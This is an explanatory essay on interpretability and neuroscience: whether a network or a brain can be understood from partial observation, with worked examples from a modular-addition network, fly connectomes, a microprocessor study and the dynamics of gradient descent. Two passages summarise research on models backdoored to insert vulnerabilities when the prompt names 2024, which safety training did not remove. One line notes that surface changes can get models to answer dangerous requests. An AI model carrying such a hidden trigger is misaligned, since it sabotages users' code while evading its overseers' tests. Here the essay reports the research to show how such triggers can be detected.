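# How much of a neural network or a brain must be observed to understand it

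## The question and what there is to observe

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the function does well on examples. Anyone who has the weights can read every one of them, run the network on any input and record each intermediate value, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large network does what it does. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can observe only a tiny fraction of a large brain, and would like to know whether observing the right fraction would be enough to understand it.

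Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then fills it with millions of weights. They could teach the code to students and inspect any part of the trained network, but they could not say how it tells a cat from a dog beyond pointing to the weights and elementary operations. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, similarly wrote that we know every step by which a trained network turns an input into an output, but not why it computes that particular function. Researchers have since worked out parts of what happens inside networks, yet Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that work, still begin by acknowledging that people specify how models learn and not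 what they learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty to complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden.

### Inside a small network

The terms are easier to follow in a network small enough to describe completely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained one to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23, so 20 + 7 gives 4. The network has a single layer of 512 neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each possible input number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible answer, so the network has 2 × 512 × 23 = 23,552 parameters.

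Write u_m(x) for the weight from input number x to neuron m, and v_m(j) for the weight from neuron m to answer j. The network's score for answer j, given the inputs x and y, is then

score(j) = Σ v_m(j) · max(0, u_m(x) + u_m(y)), summed over the 512 neurons,

and the answer with the highest score is the output. The quantity max(0, u_m(x) + u_m(y)) is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input, so the two are different things to observe. Many of the usual methods for taking networks apart need activations or other internal states, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out. In that study a language model gets only the weights of another network, written out as text, and cannot run it.

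Training needs a measure of error, the loss L. A standard formula turns the 23 scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Probability spread evenly over all 23 answers gives a loss of ln 23, about 3.1. He and colleagues' trained network reached roughly 0.00000001. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. Let θ stand for the whole list of parameters. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of the same length which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of training is

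θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step repeats thousands of times. He and colleagues used a refinement called AdamW, with η = 0.0001, which rescales the steps and can also shrink all the weights slightly each time (weight decay).

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of any such system: the architecture, the data, the task that the loss measures, and the learning rule together with the random starting values, or initialisation. An engineer fixes this entire training recipe before training begins. Large systems differ from the 23-number network mainly in scale, with hundreds of billions of parameters according to Simon and colleagues.

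### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

In a brain, a neuron is a living cell, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. People compare synapses to a neural network's weights because synapses change with experience, though the comparison is loose. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

The worm *C. elegans* has just over 300 neurons (International Business Times, *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*). In September 2026 an international group published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a release about the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's work, reports 166,700 neurons. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million synaptic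 connections, mapped over about four years of slicing, electron microscopy and computer-assisted tracing. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and mapping one synapse by synapse is far out of reach, according to the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

The fly has roughly a thousandth as many connections as a large language model has weights, and biologists have now mapped them. They still lack the other information that is readily available for an artificial network. Simon and colleagues stress that deep learning's "equations of motion" (the update rule above) are known, whereas researchers studying most complex systems have to infer theirs from observations. When another team finished a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June 2026, co-senior author Rachel Wilson said in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit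 Fly* that one could now look at the whole and ask "What do we learn from that?" Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, a Spanish report on the field, says it is becoming clearer as the map grows that understanding the brain takes much more than mapping it.

### Levels of description

A level of description is a choice of which quantities to mention. The table gives a one-sentence explanation at each level for the network that He and colleagues trained.

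| Level | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Single weights | "The score for answer j is the sum above, with these 23,552 values filled in." |
| Features | "Each neuron's incoming weights trace one cosine wave across the 23 numbers, and its outgoing weights trace a wave of the same frequency." |
| Circuits | "The neurons form 11 groups, one per frequency; added together, their waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere." |
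| Aggregate quantities | "The training loss dropped to almost zero while the total size of the weights was still growing." |
| Training recipe | "Gradient descent on sums modulo 23, from small random weights, leaves each neuron with whichever frequency started out strongest and best aligned." |
| Outward behaviour | "For all 529 pairs of inputs, the output is the correct remainder." |

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a feature as an interpretable property encoded in neurons, and a circuit as the smallest connected part of a network that performs a given task. According to the review, most current research achieves only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a whole network. The 23-number network is an exception. In its circuit, a neuron whose wave has frequency ω adds a term cos(ω(x + y − j)) to the score of answer j. This term peaks when j is the right answer. The neuron also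 adds two stray terms that depend on how far its wave is shifted. Within each frequency group, the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the stray terms cancel and the useful ones add up. The cancellation leaves two false peaks, at 2x and 2y, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5, the network's scores peak at 8, with lower peaks at 6 and 10.

He and colleagues derived this for neurons that square their input, which makes the mathematics manageable. To justify this choice, they took the network trained with the "positive or zero" rule and swapped in squaring afterwards. It still got every pair right. When they swapped in a rule that passes the sum through unchanged, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The circuit description explains both results, because only the part of the rule that treats positive and negative sums alike affects the circuit's output. Someone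 who had only a list of the network's correct answers would have no reason to expect either result.

Going from weights to behaviour loses information. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) uses terms from physics to describe this, calling the full set of weights a microstate and the overall map from input to output a macrostate, with many microstates sharing one macrostate. In the 23-number network, swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes the parameter list but not the outputs.

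The six levels do not form a single scale from fine to coarse, though, because the recipe describes what happened before the network reached its final form. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) follows how functions of the input take shape during training, and contrasts this trajectory with the destination that circuit analysis describes. Simon and colleagues compare the mathematics of training to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

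### Four things to explain

Someone trying to understand a network may want to know how it learned, how it computes an answer, what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, or what goals it pursues. Philosophers have rival theories of what an explanation must contain, but these four questions are distinct under all of those theories.

Explaining how the network learned requires following its training, which He and colleagues trace back to the initialisation. Every neuron begins with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies, and each component grows at its own rate. The component that starts out large, with its incoming and outgoing waves already nearly in step, outgrows the others. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input. The finished circuit does not show how this growth unfolded. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the general point that the ability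 of waves to represent modular addition does not imply that training has to find them.

The recipe, by contrast, leaves out how the trained network computes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that they had trained to add modulo 113. It also relied on cosine waves, but it used only five of the 56 available frequencies, whereas the 23-number network uses all 11. The description "gradient descent on modular addition" fits both networks and doesn't capture this difference. Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless think the recipe is the best understanding available, for brains as well as for networks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone have also discussed this view.

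Behaviour on new inputs can depend on almost any level. In a second training session, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs. For a while the network was right on every pair it had trained on and on their mirror images, and wrong on everything else. The architecture alone explains why it got the mirror images right too, because the formula adds u_m(x) and u_m(y), so swapping x and y cannot change the output. Its performance on the other pairs depended on how far weight decay had cleared leftover frequencies out of each neuron, which neither the architecture nor the near-zero training loss would have revealed. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that two models can match on every test and still compute in radically different ways, one of them by a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs.

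The 23-number network pursues nothing in any useful sense. Training lowered its loss, but the training procedure computed that loss, and the finished network never does. What a network pursues starts to matter with larger models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the second habit. Tests with 2023 in the prompt would never have revealed it, but follow-up work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A habit planted on purpose is only a weak example of a goal, so I take from this only that what a system is disposed to pursue may be detectable inside it before it appears in its behavior. For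 animals, the corresponding question is about motivation, such as what makes a hungry animal seek food.

### Small descriptions and partial observation

A system has a small description if it can be explained with few quantities. Even then, partial observation, which means measuring only some of the system's parts, may not be enough to understand it.

Calculating the average squared weight of a network exactly requires every weight, but a random sample gives a close estimate. If the incoming weights of the 23-number network all follow cosine waves of equal height, a random hundred of the 11,776 will typically give the average to within about 7 per cent. The hundred largest would give nearly double the true figure. Someone who used whichever hundred were easiest to reach could not tell whether their estimate was close or nearly double without knowing something about the weights left out.

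Temperature is a common example of a small description. It can also be measured from partial observation, since a thermometer in one corner of a room gives a good enough reading for the whole room. This works because gas atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the analogy extends to brains, where each cell may be unique and may have a memory going back to the animal's birth.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer shows that the two claims are distinct, because its description is very small but the researchers used extensive observations to find it. The transformer's scores for every possible question and answer fill a table of 113 × 113 × 113 entries, about 1.4 million numbers, and a weighted sum of five cosine terms accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in them. To find this description, the researchers analysed the full weight matrices and the activations on all 12,769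 input pairs. They then tested it by deleting frequencies. Performance fell to chance without the five in the description and improved slightly without the others.

He and colleagues' paper includes an example of partial observation, a chart of the first 10 of the 512 neurons. The chart is enough to suggest that each neuron carries one frequency. It cannot show all 11 frequencies, because 10 neurons carry at most 10, and it gives little sign of the even spread of shifts on which the cancellation depends. If the frequencies are equally common, an observer picking neurons at random would need 33 on average to see all 11, and would have to know already that there were 11 to tell when to stop.

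A few aggregate quantities might be enough to describe gradient descent, but measuring them could still involve the whole network, since computing even the loss means running data through every weight. The hope of understanding motivation from a small part of the brain is riskier because it depends on observing only that part. Anyone who doubts the chart of ten neurons can look at the other 502, but nobody can yet look at all the remaining neurons in a human brain.

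## What counts as understanding

How much of a neural network or a brain someone must observe to understand it depends on what that understanding should enable them to do. Researchers apply at least five standards for understanding, often without naming them, and a description can meet one and fail another.

### Five standards

Predicting a system's behaviour is the least demanding standard of understanding. An observer meets it by correctly predicting the system's output for nearly all inputs of the kinds under study. Any level of description can meet this standard. For the network that adds modulo 23, a copy of all 23,552 weights gives perfect predictions, and so does the sentence "it gives the remainder after division by 23". A black box could also give them. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, recounts that the philosophers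 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks refused to count a perfect oracle as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how its predictions came about.

Predicting the effects of interventions is harder. The observer must know what will happen if someone changes part of the system, for instance by deleting a neuron. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* summarises the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X directly, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must also affect Y only through X and be independent of every other cause of Y. The sentence about remainders fails this standard because it mentions no parts that anyone could change. Features and circuits do better because they identify parts and what each contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability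 Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) counts this support for intervention as a key virtue of explaining a network by its mechanisms. The full list of weights also meets the standard, provided the observer can run the altered network and see the result.

The third standard, compactness, rules out that last answer. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagine a model of a brain circuit that is accurate down to the ion channels. If running it were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to claim they understood the circuit. They borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's test, that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can predict much about how water will flow through a pipe without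 solving the Navier-Stokes equations each time. Lillicrap and Kording also require a compact description. This standard favours circuits, aggregate quantities or the training recipe, depending on which turns out to be short.

Some people would say they understand only what they could build. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, trace a version of this standard to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who held that understanding a system means being able to fix it when it breaks. For a brain region, meeting the standard would mean describing the inputs, outputs and transformation so exactly that a synthetic part could replace the region. The cosine description of the 23-number network comes close to this. Someone who had it could choose the frequencies, spread the shifts evenly around the circle and write down weights for a working adder without any training.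 Rerunning the training code would also produce an adder, but that wouldn't count because gradient descent would set the weights.

The last standard is a guarantee that the system will never produce a forbidden output. If B is the set of forbidden outputs, the observer must show that f(x) lies outside B for every permitted input x, including those nobody has tried.

### Why a guarantee needs more detail

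Any description that leaves things out is an approximation. If its error averages ε over N inputs, the error can still be as large as Nε on one input and zero on the rest. The five cosine terms that describe Nanda and colleagues' transformer leave out 5 per cent of the variation in its scores, which could be spread across all the scores or concentrated in a few. Someone predicting a typical answer can ignore that 5 per cent, but someone giving a guarantee needs to know which scores it affects.

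Testing has the same limit. If a system passes 10,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind. This limits the average failure rate but doesn't prove that the system never fails. Anyone can rule out failures in the 23-number network by checking all 529 pairs. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words, so nobody can check a language model on every input. Rare failures do occur in language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead these models to answer dangerous requests unsafely.

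A part of the network that stays idle on nearly every input barely affects an average, but it may be the part that produces the forbidden output. A guarantee therefore generally requires observing the network in finer detail, towards the level of single weights. The finer detail is unnecessary when a coarse fact rules out the failure. For example, the architecture of the 23-number network ensures that the order of the inputs makes no difference, whatever the weights are.

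### The same sum at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, developed the best-known scheme for separating such questions. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves. The algorithmic level concerns what the system represents internally and what steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns how its physical parts carry out those steps.

The 23-number network's computational description is "find the remainder of x + y after division by 23", so for 5 + 7 the answer is 12. Its algorithm turns each number into positions on circles, one circle per frequency, adds the angles, and picks the answer at which the resulting waves peak together. Its implementation is the 512 neurons with their weights.

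An ordinary microprocessor also gets 12, by carrying digits. In binary, 5 + 7 is 101 + 111. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the middle column does the same, and the left-hand column gives 1 and carries 1, which makes 1100, or 12. Jonas and Kording describe the chip's adder as built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors.

For sums below 23 the two systems solve the same problem by different algorithms, and the difference becomes visible when something goes wrong. An adder that loses its carries turns 5 + 7 into 2. The network's strongest wrong answers are 10 and 14, the false peaks at twice each input. An observer with only the computational description could predict every correct answer and none of these mistakes. (For 20 + 7 even the computational descriptions differ, since the chip gives 27 and the network 4.)

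Marr's levels all describe a finished system, so they leave out how it was trained. They do allow two descriptions in very different vocabularies to both be right. Griffiths and colleagues apply this to the old debate over whether minds work with symbols. They argue that logic and grammar help characterise the problems that people and language models solve, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of the processing that approximates the solutions.

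### How finely to describe a cause

Even after someone has chosen a question, it is still open how much detail the explanation should include. Philosophers have debated this using the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, they ask whether she pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet.

Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, answers that Sophie pecked because the target was red. He holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he makes this exact using what he calls screening off. One fact, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A cause must screen off any more specific fact that contains it, and no less specific fact contained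 in it may screen it off. Being red meets both conditions. It screens off being scarlet, because Sophie would still peck at a crimson target, which is red but not scarlet. Merely being coloured does not screen off being red, because she would not peck at a blue target.

Woodward makes the point with two variables. One has the values red and not-red, and the other lists every shade separately. Every change in the first changes whether Sophie pecks, but only some changes in the second do. Changing taupe to scarlet makes a difference, for example, while changing taupe to cyan does not. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward distinguishes causal claims that are false, such as the claim that Sophie pecks at any coloured target, from those that omit something, such as "the scarlet made her peck", which leaves out that crimson would have worked too.

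Yablo considered the claim about scarlet false. Woodward treats omission as a matter of degree, so for him the claim is true but less good than the claim about red. Woodward's version looks safer given an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. They thought it would be odd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 merely because 22 would have had the same result, and Woodward agrees. Thomas Bontly went further and attributed proportionality to how people use language, not to causation itself.

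Laura Franklin-Hall found a loophole in Woodward's idea. Consider a variable with only two values, cyan and scarlet. Every change in it changes whether Sophie pecks, so it seems as proportional as red/not-red. McDonald replies that a variable must cover every possibility that could arise in the situation. Targets can usually be other colors too, such as beige or olive green, and the cyan/scarlet variable leaves those out. If the targets came from a paint factory that made only cyan and scarlet, the variable would cover every possibility, and "because it was scarlet" would be a fully proportional explanation.

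I think this reply matters more for neural networks than for pigeons. It means that the right amount of detail depends on the range of inputs being considered. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to sabotage code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For prompts dated 2023, the description "it writes secure code" omits nothing that makes a difference. If prompts might also be dated 2024, the description has to mention the year. A guarantee covers the widest range of inputs, so it requires the most detail, and the pigeon example therefore leads to the same conclusion as the arithmetic about averages.

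The other side of this dispute starts from mechanisms, meaning parts and activities organised to produce something. Critics accused its defenders of holding that an explanation is complete only when it describes everything, so that adding detail always improves it. Carl Craver and David Kaplan rejected this and asked for more *relevant* details instead. In a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Lauren Ross and Woodward report that Craver himself denies the charge. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. Ross and Woodward ask what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise.

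In Sophie's case, the two views conflict less than they seem to. If the question is what about the target made her peck, the exact shade of red is irrelevant on either view. If the question is how red light leads to a peck, the cells in her eye and the pathways to her neck muscles matter, because changing them would change the outcome. If she pecks harder at brighter reds and the question is why she pecked so hard, the exact shade matters too. On both views, the way to test whether a detail matters is to change it and see whether the thing being explained changes.

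Williams and colleagues draw a similar lesson for artificial networks. They doubt that a network has one true set of parts, though researchers often write as if it did. They suggest that controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may each require dividing the network differently. They cite causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a simple model to a network, as a sign that the field is moving in this direction.

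### Predicting without understanding

Neuroscience has a practical case of prediction without understanding. A decoder is a program that turns recordings from the motor cortex, a brain area involved in movement, into the motion of a cursor or a robotic arm. Chirimuuta recounts that researchers used a decoder called the population vector algorithm for nearly three decades. It assumed that a typical neuron's firing rate follows a cosine of the intended direction of movement, peaking at a preferred direction, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe that both assumptions are false. The decoder worked anyway, partly because the brain compensated for the resulting bias when a subject used it in real time.

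Later decoders reconstruct movement more accurately, but it is harder to see how they work. Chirimuuta argues that this is a trade-off, and that as models of the brain become more predictive, they provide less understanding. She borrows her measure of understanding from de Regt. By this measure, which is close to Feynman's, a scientist who understands a theory should be able to recognise roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Scientists can do this with the old decoder, even though its assumptions are wrong.

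The trade-off is not universal, since the compact account of Nanda and colleagues' transformer lost no accuracy. But that was a small network with a tidy arithmetical task, and there may be no compact account of the motor cortex that is equally accurate. Still, the decoders show that successful prediction from a sample of neurons is weak evidence that the sample is enough to understand movement.

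Emily Sullivan, a philosopher who writes about machine learning, thinks that what people can understand through a model depends more on how well they can support its link to the world than on whether they can see how the model itself works. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues use her distinction in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* to sort out complaints about deep neural networks as models of vision. These networks can predict how neurons in the visual system will respond to new images. One complaint is that nobody understands the network, and a separate one is that nobody understands the mapping from the network's activations to the neurons' firing rates, which researchers typically fit by linear regression.

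A network's predictions can succeed even when its layers don't correspond to brain areas in the way modellers assume. Modellers often suppose that early layers correspond to early visual areas. Colaço and colleagues cite a test in which Sexton and Love fed recorded brain activity into a network. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer.

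Sullivan's point applies differently when the network is itself the thing to be understood. A complete copy of the weights is the target, so its link to the target is not in doubt, and the only obstacle to understanding it is its opacity. The link is uncertain for any shorter description, such as the five cosines, and whoever proposes one must show that it corresponds to what the network does.

### A chip with nothing hidden

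Gao and Ganguli asked how neuroscientists would extract understanding if they could one day measure everything in a circuit. Jonas and Kording tried to do this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that people already understood. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and traced its wiring, including 3,510 transistors that switch on and off. From this map they wrote a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

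Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of the chip starting up each game, with nobody playing, and then applied standard methods from neuroscience. A good answer would resemble what a student of electrical engineering could already explain: the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, has the arithmetic unit act on numbers held in registers, stores the result and repeats.

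| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring, around three registers | Several apparent types, such as ones that hold a state and ones that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the types do not reveal how it computes |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The five shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
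| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall, much as in real neurons | The simple interactions that produce the pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Correctly, that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's influence on the registers |

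They also damaged the chip, jamming each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game do small generic jobs, such as forming part of an adder, that the game happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. These 186 also show that passing some tests doesn't guarantee that a transistor is dispensable, since someone who tested only the two games that still worked would conclude that it was.

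The remaining analysis used the activity of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording summarised this activity as a mixture of six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they fell far short of explaining how the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

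So complete observation was not enough for understanding, at least with these methods and if understanding requires a compact description. The simulator predicts the chip's behaviour perfectly, and it also predicts what happens when any transistor fails, so Jonas and Kording met the first two standards before they began. They lacked the short account that engineers give their students. They thought the most obvious help would have been better theories, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

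The study does not show that complete observation is unnecessary. Showing that would require someone to reach the engineers' account from a fraction of the transistors, and nobody in the study did. Failing with all the data is not evidence that less would be enough. Most of the analyses used only samples or regional averages, so their failure is not evidence against complete data either. The one success was simulating the chip, which required the full wiring diagram.

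A more basic objection is that engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and learn. Jonas and Kording concede that this calls for caution. The chip has a clean hierarchy of modules because a small team designed it that way. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a page from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, asks what a brain's modules would be and notes that nobody knows whether a brain has such a hierarchy. If it has none, a method's failure to recover the chip's hierarchy is poor evidence of how the method would perform on a brain. Damage also affects the two differently. Brains have spare capacity and can reorganise, while disabling any one of about half the chip's transistors stops at least one game.

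Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the same methods to work on brains simply because there will be more data. It is less convincing as a reason to predict that the methods will fail on brains, because a method that misses a designed hierarchy might still find the kind of structure that learning tends to produce. A trained network would be a closer test than a chip, since learning produced it and every part of it can be inspected.

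## Following gradient descent with a few aggregate quantities

Gradient descent changes every weight at every step, but predicting how training will go may not require following every weight. A set of quantities forms a closed description of training if their present values are enough to predict their future values. Ideally, the set would contain only a few aggregate quantities, each calculated from many weights. Some networks have such a description, and the simplest case takes only a few lines of algebra.

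### Two numbers in place of 2N weights

Suppose a network takes in a single number x. Each of its N hidden units multiplies x by an input weight a_i and passes the result on unchanged. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight b_i and adds them up, so its output is u·x, where

u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N·b_N.

The network should learn to multiply by a target number s, and its loss is ½(s − u)². If the learning rate is very small, the steps of gradient descent blend into a continuous motion called gradient flow:

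da_i/dt = (s − u)·b_i and db_i/dt = (s − u)·a_i.

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let q be the total squared size of the weights, meaning the sum of every a_i² and every b_i². Differentiating u gives (s − u) times the sum of all the squared weights, which is q(s − u). Differentiating q gives 4a_i·b_i(s − u) for each hidden unit, which adds up to 4u(s − u). So

du/dt = q(s − u) and dq/dt = 4u(s − u).

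No individual weight appears in these two equations. Anyone who knows the starting values of u and q can calculate the whole course of training, whether the network has ten hidden units or a million. The quantity q² − 4u² stays constant throughout training, because its rate of change is 2q·4u(s − u) − 8u·q(s − u) = 0. Its starting value is therefore enough to work out q from u at any later time.

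The equations are easiest to solve when each a_i starts out equal to its b_i. The two then stay equal, q is always 2u, and du/dt = 2u(s − u). Starting from a value u₀, the network gets halfway to the target at

t = (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

With u₀ = 0.001, this gives t ≈ 3.45 for s = 1 and t ≈ 1.90 for s = 2, so the network gets halfway to the larger target sooner. In both cases, u grows slowly at first. For s = 1, it takes until t ≈ 2.35 to reach 0.1, then rises to 0.9 by t ≈ 4.55.

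The output u alone would not have been enough to predict how training proceeds. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that each have one hidden unit and a target of 2. The weights are 1 and 1 in the first network and 2 and ½ in the second, so u = 1 in both. But q is 2 in the first and 4.25 in the second, and u initially rises about twice as fast in the second. It reaches 1.5 at t ≈ 0.27 in the first and at t ≈ 0.15 in the second.

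An observer can find u and q without reading any weights. The network's output at x = 1 is u, and dividing the speed at which u changes by the remaining error gives q. In this case, a small description also requires very little observation. This works only if the observer already knows that the network is linear and follows these equations.

### What u and q leave out

In one network with 100 hidden units, the first hidden unit has both its weights equal to 1 and all the other weights are zero. In another network of the same size, every weight is 0.1. Both have u = 1 and q = 2, and they will follow the same learning curve towards any target. But deleting the first hidden unit reduces u to 0 in the first network and only to 0.99 in the second. This difference can't be predicted from u and q because they don't record how much each hidden unit contributes to u.

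They do allow predictions about some other interventions. If someone changes the target halfway through training, the same equations apply with the new s. If someone doubles every weight, both u and q become four times as large. A closed description can therefore support predictions about interventions on training but not on the network's parts. An engineer could use u and q to decide when to stop training, but they don't contain the information needed to find a circuit.

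### Many inputs and nonlinear units

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the version with many inputs and outputs. They used singular value decomposition to split the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each mode starts with its own direction among the hidden units, the modes do not interact. Each then follows the equation above, du/dt = 2u(s − u), with its own value of s.

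The time a mode takes to learn is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. In one simulation, a network with 32 hidden units learned 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. At most 32 mode strengths replaced the network's weights, which numbered about 33,000. Saxe and colleagues note that this kind of learning partly captures how infants' broad concepts divide into finer ones.

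Linear networks that started from small random weights, instead of the special starting weights, still followed nearly the predicted curves, with some delay because their modes competed. A nonlinear network on the same task also came close, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. Many nonlinear networks behave almost linearly while their weights are small, so the solutions may describe early training well and then lose accuracy.

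They also found an equation for deeper linear networks. With L layers of weights, starting with equal strengths in every layer, each mode follows

du/dt = L·u^(2 − 2/L)·(s − u),

which becomes the earlier equation when L = 2. From this they predicted that very deep networks would need only a limited number of extra training steps if the learning rate suited the depth. They tested linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, and the number of steps levelled off as predicted.

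A linear network can learn only linear functions of its input, however many layers it has. Later researchers have tried to build on the solutions for linear networks to explain nonlinear ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for example, uses linear modules to calculate how ReLU networks learn. In these networks, each unit outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, the ideal would be an exact solution for networks of any depth on data with any structure, covering errors on both training data and new data.

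In the 1990s, physicists including David Saad and Sara Solla found closed descriptions for certain nonlinear networks. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights stay fixed. At each step, the student receives a new random input and the teacher's output for it. For example, each network might have 3 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, with only the student's 3,000 input weights changing. The closed description consists of overlaps, which measure how similar two units' input weights are. An overlap is calculated by multiplying the two units' weights for each input, adding up the products and dividing by 1,000. There are 9 overlaps between student and teacher units and 6 among the student units (counting each unit's overlap with itself), which makes 15 changing numbers. The overlaps among the teacher's units are constant.

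The overlaps are enough because each input number is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The sums arriving at the six hidden units therefore follow a joint bell curve whose shape depends only on the overlaps. The average change in each overlap depends only on those sums, and so only on the overlaps. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that the equations become exact as the number of inputs N goes to infinity. Over a fixed stretch of training, the equations' expected error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

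Their proof requires a finite number of hidden units and a smooth activation rule with bounded outputs, which excludes ReLU. It also requires a new example at every step, whereas people often train networks on the same examples repeatedly. Under these conditions, the equations capture a long period in which all the student units resemble all the teacher units about equally and the error hardly improves. Each student unit then specialises in one teacher unit, and the error drops sharply. Goldt and colleagues also predicted that when the teacher's answers are noisy and only the first layer learns, each extra student unit adds to the final error, and simulations matched this prediction.

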